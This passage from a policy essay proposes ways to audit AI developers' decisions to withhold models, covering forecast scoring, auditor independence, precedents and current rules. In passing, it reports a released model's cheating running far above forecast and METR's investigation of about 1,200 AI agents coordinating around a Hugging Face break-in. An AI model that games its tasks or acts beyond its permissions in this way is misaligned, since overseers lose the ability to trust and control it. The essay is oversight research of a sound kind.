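The GPT-2 and Mythos Preview cases are so well known that anyone qualified to judge either file would recognise it from a paragraph. Changing the names and numbers enough to prevent this would probably remove facts the panel needs.

For future decisions, it is best to convene the first panel within weeks of the decision, before there is an outcome to hide from its members. They would know about the publicity, but not about what attackers and rivals did later. They could seal their verdict until the second panel had finished, so the developer could not advertise an early approval.

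For past cases, the auditor can borrow a procedure from forensic science called linear sequential unmasking. As *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains, an examiner first describes a fingerprint from the crime scene without seeing the suspect's, then compares the two and documents any change to the original description. The FBI moved towards this approach partly because it had wrongly matched Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint to one from the 2004 Madrid bombings. According to *Biased and Biasing*, an official review of that error pointed to circular reasoning.

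In an audit, panel members would give a verdict based on the original file, then read about later events and record any change to their verdict, with a reason. A computer science conference tried something similar in 2023 by showing reviewers the authors' names only after they had submitted a review. *The Role of Author Identities in Peer Review* (Shah, 2023) examined 451 of these reviews and found that the overall score later changed in 32 (7.1%). Reviewers who already knew who the authors were made changes about as often as those who did not, so seeing the names probably did not cause most of the changes.

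Unmasking in stages shows how far new information moved each reviewer, but not how much they were influenced by what they already knew. The auditor can at least ask every member which case they think they are reading, and separately report the verdicts of those who guess correctly. If nearly everyone guesses correctly, as they surely would for GPT-2, the finding on whether the decision was reasonable deserves less confidence than one from a panel that met at the time of the decision.

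### Scoring the forecasts in the file

Nobody can check a forecast of the harm that an early release would have caused, because the release did not happen. But the file also contains forecasts that events will settle, such as when a rival will catch up or how many flaws defenders will fix by a given date. The usual way to score these is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts:

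score = (forecast − result)²

The result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If a developer gives a 60% chance that an open-weight match will appear within six months, it scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if one does and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if none does. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

Under this formula, a developer can expect its best score by reporting the probability it believes. If it believes the chance is 60% and writes 60%, it expects an average score of 0.24. If it instead writes 90% to make the danger look more urgent or its lead look shorter, it expects a worse average of 0.33.

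A common objection is that developers will write forecasts too vague to score. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic predicted that models as capable as Mythos would be widely available within six to twelve months, but gave no probability. GLM-5.3, the closest open-weight match, was due about three months after the prediction. Anthropic was right if it meant "within twelve months at the latest" but wrong if it meant "not for another six months".

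A forecast needs to define "match" as well as give a probability and a date. Suppose Anthropic had put 60% on an open-weight match within six months of that prediction. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview scored 57.2. If a match means coming within five points, the forecast scores 0.16. If it means equalling Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 doesn't qualify and the forecast could score 0.36. The developer has to name the test, the score, the deadline and who will run the test. If a file lacks these details, a panel can reject it on the day it arrives, while the developer can still correct it.

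OpenAI has shown that a developer can make precise forecasts about its own model and publish the failures. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) predicted how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 ways. They revised their method after the model's release but fixed the predictions before looking at the results. One kind of cheating was 21 times as common as they had predicted, at 35.2 cases per 100,000 instead of 1.7.

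The researchers had also registered a simple rival forecast in advance, that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. On average, their own method did no better. Without that comparison, readers would have seen mainly the strong correlation between predicted and actual rates. These forecasts concern everyday misbehaviour in a released model, so they don't show that anyone can predict attacks. A developer could use the same approach to predict how often a new filter will block legitimate biologists or security staff.

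### Why one case is not enough

A single score is weak evidence of whether a developer forecasts well. Suppose some events happen 60% of the time. A careful developer gives each a 60% chance, and an overconfident one gives each 90%. After one event, the overconfident developer has the better score 60% of the time, because it scores better whenever the event happens. After 40 independent events, it has the better average only about 2% of the time.

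An audit can collect 40 scores even if there are never 40 well-known decisions to withhold a model, because one file can contain several forecasts. Ten decisions with four forecasts each would be enough. Auditors can also combine files from different developers to learn how well developers as a group predict their rivals. Developers should also write files for dangerous models that they decide to release, which would reduce the selective-labels problem.

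In practice auditors would need more than that, because forecasts about the same model tend to fail together. If a rival makes an unexpected breakthrough, every forecast that assumed slow progress will be wrong. A good forecasting record would also be only indirect evidence about the chance of serious harm, which is the most important number in the file. Someone who can predict when Chinese developers will catch up may not be able to predict what criminals will do.

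### How a developer could game the file

A developer that knows an auditor will read its file might list every conceivable harm so that it can later claim to have foreseen whatever happens. Requiring a probability for each harm makes this harder, because a developer that rated many harms as likely would look wrong if none of them occurred.

A developer could also get an excellent Brier score by filling the file with easy forecasts, such as giving a 95% chance to near-certainties. The remedy is to have outsiders set some of the questions and to compare the developer's score with that of a simple rule, as Williams and colleagues did. For open-weight substitutes, the rule could be to assume the usual lag of four to seven months that AISI has measured. A developer that can't beat this rule has not shown any special knowledge of its rivals.

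The estimated chance of serious harm is the hardest figure to protect from manipulation. If a company that wants publicity writes 5% instead of 1%, later events are unlikely to prove it wrong. An auditor can ask independent forecasters the same question at the same time and publish both estimates. The panel should also see internal messages from the weeks before the decision, which might show that staff were discussing a shortage of computing capacity when the file listed only criminal misuse as a reason. A developer could still game the audit, but it would have to keep its file, messages and forecasts consistent, which is harder than writing a good announcement afterwards.

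### Fixed review dates

Commey proposes reopening a decision before the next generation of models if new foreign weights appear, the cost of running a model falls sharply, there is evidence that users are removing safeguards, or promised protection is not deployed. These triggers are useful, but somebody has to notice them, and a developer that profits from a restriction may not be looking. Reviews on fixed dates would take place even if nobody noticed a trigger.

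OpenAI promised to discuss GPT-2 again after six months, and Anthropic promised to report on Glasswing within 90 days, according to a blog post by the AI vendor WaveSpeed. Anthropic published its first figures well before that deadline. But its promise to report did not commit it to reconsidering its decision, and neither company said what findings would change its decision.

Four dates would suit a case like Mythos:

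- **30 days.** An auditor has to sample blocked requests before Anthropic deletes its traffic records.
- **90 days.** The usual deadline for fixing a reported flaw has passed for the first reports, so the auditor can count patches.
- **Six months.** By then an open-weight substitute has often appeared.
- **One year, and every year after that.** Break-ins that went unnoticed at first have had time to come to light.

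At each review date, the developer would update the file and either renew the restriction, giving reasons, or change it. If the developer misses a date, the restriction should not lapse automatically, at least where lifting it means publishing weights, because publication cannot be undone. The missed review should instead go on the public record.

A large change to the restriction should start a new file. On 6 October 2026, a day before the six-month date, Anthropic announced that Glasswing members would move to the "Specialized Access" tier of its verification programme, which also covers newer models. The reasons for restricting Mythos Preview in April may not justify restricting its successors in October, when GLM-5.3 was already public.

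### A verdict in separate findings

The auditor should report each finding separately, because a single yes or no would hide the cases where the two panels disagree.

| Finding | Who makes it | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the feared capability was real | Second panel | Yes, partly or no, with the tests it relied on |
| Whether attackers would have lacked it | Second panel | A date for each group of attackers |
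| What the delay achieved | Second panel | The share of planned protection in place before a substitute arrived |
| What the delay cost | Second panel | A range in money, plus a description of losses that have no clear price |
| Whether the decision was reasonable at the time | First panel | The number of members on each side, with their estimates |
| Whether the developer followed its own rules | The auditor | The clause, the version in force and the relevant dates |

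Each finding needs its own confidence level. An auditor might be nearly certain that a capability was real but have only a rough idea of what was lost because of the delay. Findings also need dates, because a restriction can be worthwhile for the first four months and unnecessary after that.

Journalists and the developer's publicists will still try to reduce the findings to one word. The auditor can make this harder by opening with one sentence that states both panels' conclusions, for example that the decision was reasonable when the developer made it but probably prevented little harm.

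Auditors should be allowed to answer "cannot be determined" to any of these questions, as long as they name the missing record. For example, an auditor might be unable to say what a delay achieved because nobody tracked which patches users had installed. Once the auditor reports this, the developer knows what to track next time, and a later panel can treat a repeat of the gap as a failure of ordinary care.

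## Who should carry out the audit

A developer could follow every step of this method and still get the verdict it wanted if it picked the panels or could cut material from their reports. The auditor therefore has to be independent, but independence can be partial. An organisation can refuse a developer's money, for example, and still rely on the developer for access.

### The parts of independence

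An auditor's independence depends on who appoints it (and so usually decides what it will examine), who pays it, who gives it access to the evidence, and who may publish or redact its report. If the developer controls all of these, the audit is an internal review.

| | Internal review | Invited evaluator | Standing expert panel | Public investigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | The developer | The developer | The panel's founders or a government | Elected officials |
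| Who pays | The developer | The developer or the evaluator's donors | A government, or nobody if members volunteer | Taxpayers |
| Who grants access | The developer | The developer | Whoever submits the evidence | The law |
| Who may publish | The developer | The evaluator, if its terms allow | Usually the panel | The investigator |
| Who may redact | The developer | Usually the developer | Depends on the terms | The investigator, within legal limits |
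| Time to a report | Days to weeks | Weeks to months | Weeks to months | A year or more |
| Credibility | Low | Moderate | Depends on the members | High, unless its own government has a stake |

Internal reviewers can see everything and start at once, but readers can't tell what they left out. Outsiders are more independent but have less access. Reuel and colleagues compared 186 reports that developers issued at release with 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders. The outsiders covered social harms such as bias more broadly and rigorously, but only developers could give reliable figures on things like costs and the origin of training data. Outsiders should therefore audit withholding decisions, with the same access as the developer's own staff.

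### METR at OpenAI

The best recent example of an invited evaluator is METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, work at its offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out 44 days after the period it examined. The researchers had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They used these to show how roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated, which nobody could have worked out from public information.

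METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and excluded from it a later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure and the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to thirty.

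METR had some protection because OpenAI had agreed at the outset that METR could describe the scope and terms of the work. METR states at the start of its report that OpenAI made no other redactions important to the report's conclusions. METR also got more data by writing down what was missing. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, but it invited the team back twice after reading its drafts, and supplied a fuller set of transcripts.

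METR acknowledged in a footnote that its work relies on good relationships with companies. It knew that its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for admitting this. The admission shows that even an evaluator that refuses payment has a reason to be gentle if it needs the developer's permission to come back.

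OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day. METR had not seen it in advance, and checking it was outside the agreed scope, so METR does not vouch for it in its own report.

According to The Decoder, METR says a thorough investigation would need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, searches of the training data and the ability to run every model involved. An auditor reviewing a decision to withhold a model could usually work without the training data.

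### The cryptographers' panel

On 16 November 2026, Anthropic gave several cryptographers a set of mathematical results about lattices, including a new quantum attack. Lattices are the basis of a leading kind of encryption meant to resist quantum computers. Fourteen days later, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The group found that using the attack against current US standards would take vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already impractical. It advised organisations to continue moving to the new encryption.

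The panel could work this fast because its members already knew the subject and because a mathematical proof contains most of the evidence needed to check it. By contrast, much of the evidence needed to audit a decision to withhold a model is in company records or concerns what other people did.

Even in mathematics, the panel had to rely on Anthropic for some of its information. Anthropic said it had found no better attack that would work on ordinary computers, and the panel could only report this. The panel urged AI developers to share what they had tried, which systems had withstood attack and how much effort they had spent on each, but it could not demand those records.

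CIRG names its 21 members, who serve in a personal capacity, so readers can look up their interests. But Otto (2026) reported in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that CIRG had not explained on its website how it chooses cases, how it will publish findings or whether it has any formal authority. The person who announced the group works at Anthropic, though he said the group was independent of the company.

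### The bird flu papers of 2012

The closest earlier case of a panel revisiting a decision to withhold comes from biology. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, made up of outside experts who advise the government, reviewed both teams' papers before publication. In December 2011 it unanimously recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work.

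Just over three months later, the board reversed itself, voting unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 for publication of Fouchier's after further changes. Part of the reason was new evidence. Fouchier's revised paper made clear that the ferrets infected through the air had not died, and officials had given the board a classified briefing on the risks and benefits. But the government had also failed to find a workable way to give the missing details only to scientists who needed them, partly because of export-control law.

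The first two reasons concern how dangerous the papers were, and the last concerns whether restricted access was practical. An auditor should assess danger and practicality separately, because a restriction can fail for practical reasons even when the danger is real.

Michael Osterholm, a board member who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, complained afterwards that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to get the result they wanted. Outsiders can't easily tell whether he was right, but they had reason to be suspicious, because the US National Institutes of Health had helped fund both studies and its staff also ran the board's meetings.

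The board was deciding whether the journals should keep withholding the details. It did not later check whether the delay had protected anyone, so even this precedent was not a retrospective audit.

### Air-accident investigators

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has the legal powers that the other reviewers lacked. Its investigators can compel companies to provide records and testimony. The president nominates the board's five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The NTSB usually publishes a preliminary report within about a month and a final one after one to two years.

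The US National Transportation Safety Board makes recommendations but cannot fine anyone or change a rule. Because it is separate from the aviation regulator, it can criticise the regulator too. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed abroad, the board faulted assumptions about pilots' reactions that the regulator had accepted when it approved the aircraft.

Manufacturers, airlines and unions help the NTSB to establish the facts, because they know the aircraft best. The board keeps out their lawyers and insurers, and writes the analysis itself. RAND's *Safety in the Skies* (2000) warned that these companies have a conflict of interest, since many expect to be sued over the crash. AI audits would have the same problem, because only the developer's staff know some parts of a model well.

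Legal powers matter more for auditing withholding decisions than the METR case suggests, because much of the evidence is held by others, not the developer. To judge whether restricting Mythos Preview helped, an auditor needs Apple's records of which customers installed a patch and OpenAI's logs of misuse, which Anthropic cannot hand over. An American investigator with legal powers could demand both, but could not compel Z.ai in China to provide its records.

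The NTSB investigates accidents, but withholding a model because of a false alarm doesn't produce one, so an AI equivalent would need a different trigger for its investigations. It would also need protection from the government, since it might examine government decisions such as the June 2026 suspension of Fable 5. The NTSB itself is not fully protected. In May 2025 the White House removed its vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, before his term ended.

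### What the rules require in December 2026

No current law, code or company promise described here requires anyone to review whether a decision not to release a model was warranted.

| Rule | Status | Outside review |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No audit; large developers must disclose how far outsiders took part in their risk assessments |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No audit; it largely follows California's law |
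| Illinois's SB 315 | Enacted in 2026 | An independent audit every year |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, as a way to comply with the AI Act | Outside evaluators for the riskiest models, with exceptions |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed by six companies | An external auditor of safety controls |
| Anthropic's scaling policy | The company's own promise | A review of procedure about once a year |
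| Three bills in Congress | Not law | Evaluations under a new federal regulator |

SB 53 covers some models that the public cannot use. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The law also counts giving a model to outside organisations as deployment in most cases, so it probably required Anthropic to publish a report on Mythos Preview. That report has to cover the model's risks, but the law did not require Anthropic to justify keeping the model from everyone else.

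The EU code has a similar gap. A developer that signs it must explain why a model's risks are acceptable before releasing the model. The code lists restricting a model as one way to reduce risk, but it does not require a comparable explanation of why the restriction's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

Illinois comes closest. Its law also sets rules for auditors' access and for publishing results, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised on the bill's wording. An auditor there could probably check whether a developer followed its published procedures when it withheld a model, but that would settle only whether the decision met the rule standard. California also passed laws this year to develop standards for AI auditors and to require them to register.

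President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House accord in September. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that the external auditor is to assess whether a company's internal controls work, and that a committee of the company's board will review the findings. The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) noted that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

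Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three federal bills that would let the government block dangerous models. If one passed, officials would make withholding decisions themselves, and someone would need to audit those too.

### The proposal for private auditors under public supervision

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for outside auditing. It proposes that private organisations do most of the work, because governments struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with the technology. Governments would set minimum standards and supervise the auditors through a body like the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies. That body could revoke an auditor's accreditation for poor work.

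The plan has four levels of assurance. An audit at the lowest level spends a few weeks on one system, takes the company's statements largely at face value and costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000. An audit at the second level spends months gathering direct evidence and costs about $1 million or more. The two highest levels involve continuous monitoring, could cost several million dollars a year and are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues stress that these costs are loose estimates.

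An audit of a withholding decision would need at least the second level, because the auditor has to check the developer's account of its own reasons. A $1 million audit would cost 0.5% as much as the $200 million delay in the earlier example.

The plan would also need to cover lost access and delayed benefits. Its four categories of risk are misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, poor information security and social harms such as addiction to AI. An auditor who followed the plan as written could find that a developer had released a model too readily, but would have no reason to check whether a developer had withheld a model unnecessarily.

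Brundage and colleagues also want to stop developers from choosing and paying their own auditors, a practice that has repeatedly caused trouble in other industries. They hoped for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026, but under the White House accord each company will hire its own auditor by then. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who would audit these auditors, though her firm sells AI assurance services and would gain from stricter accreditation.

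As a simple alternative, the six companies in the accord could pay into a shared fund, and a separate body could assign the auditors. Ten audits a year at $1 million each would cost each company about $1.7 million a year.

Of the two panels described earlier, the one that judges the decision file and related messages could be a standing group of experts, like the cryptographers, and could finish within weeks. The panel that examines events needs evidence from many organisations and can take a year. An accredited auditor with a legal right to that evidence would suit most cases. A public investigator would suit the largest cases and any restriction that a government ordered.

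### Dangerous and confidential evidence

The evidence for withholding a model may itself be dangerous, as developers can fairly object, but auditors often don't need the dangerous details. To check that Mythos Preview could build exploits, for instance, a reviewer needs to see reliable test results but does not need to keep a working exploit. For evidence that reviewers do have to see, Brundage and colleagues suggest showing it to a few members of the audit team on the company's premises, under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

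Secrecy still limits outside scrutiny. The biosecurity board could use its classified briefing, but outsiders could not judge how much weight the briefing deserved. In its April risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic promised to show the redacted passages to some outside reviewers and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate. That was a useful step, but it would be better still if someone other than the developer had the final say on disputed redactions.

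Commercial secrets are easier to handle. Companies already show them to financial auditors and potential buyers, sometimes through "clean teams" whose members stay out of decisions where the information would create a conflict. SB 53 also requires developers that redact a published document to keep the full text for five years, so a later auditor could ask for it. An auditor that works for several developers could pass one company's plans to another, so each developer would need a separate audit team. The delay before a retrospective audit also helps, because a sales forecast from April 2026 will be much less useful to a rival in 2027.

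### Captured reviewers

Few people understand these models well enough to audit them, and many of these people have worked for a developer or own shares in one. Barring them all could leave too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose any shares they own in it.

A developer can also ignore or abolish a panel it created. Schuett and colleagues describe how Google closed an outside AI advisory council a week after announcing it. At Axon, which makes Tasers, nine of the eleven members of an ethics board resigned when the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones without consulting them. Resigning in public was the strongest response they had. Members of an audit panel should therefore serve fixed terms that the developer cannot cut short.

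Reviewers with no link to a developer can still be biased. A panel of people who work on AI risk might be too ready to approve caution, and a panel of open-source advocates might be too ready to condemn it. Including some security staff and biologists who have been denied access to models would help, because they know how the restrictions have hindered their work.

### Whether audits would punish caution or reward it

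If auditors examined only withheld models, a developer could avoid an audit by releasing its model, so audits would penalize caution. A law could prevent this by requiring an audit of every model above a set level of capability, whether or not the developer released it. This would also give auditors the released models they need for comparison.

Developers may also worry that doubts they admit in the decision file will be used against them in court. US law deals with a similar fear in aviation by barring the NTSB's reports from lawsuits over damages, although lawyers can still use the facts its investigators gathered. The same rule for AI audits would encourage developers to write honest files without hiding the facts from victims.

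The opposite danger is that auditors will approve every restriction, for the same reason that drug regulators lean towards delay. Requiring a separate finding on the benefits lost to the restriction makes this harder. The supervising body could also test for it with the invented files that panels would read alongside real ones. Some of the invented files should describe obvious false alarms, such as a long restriction on a model no better than one that anyone can download. A panel that approves these restrictions too is failing to distinguish justified restrictions from unjustified ones.
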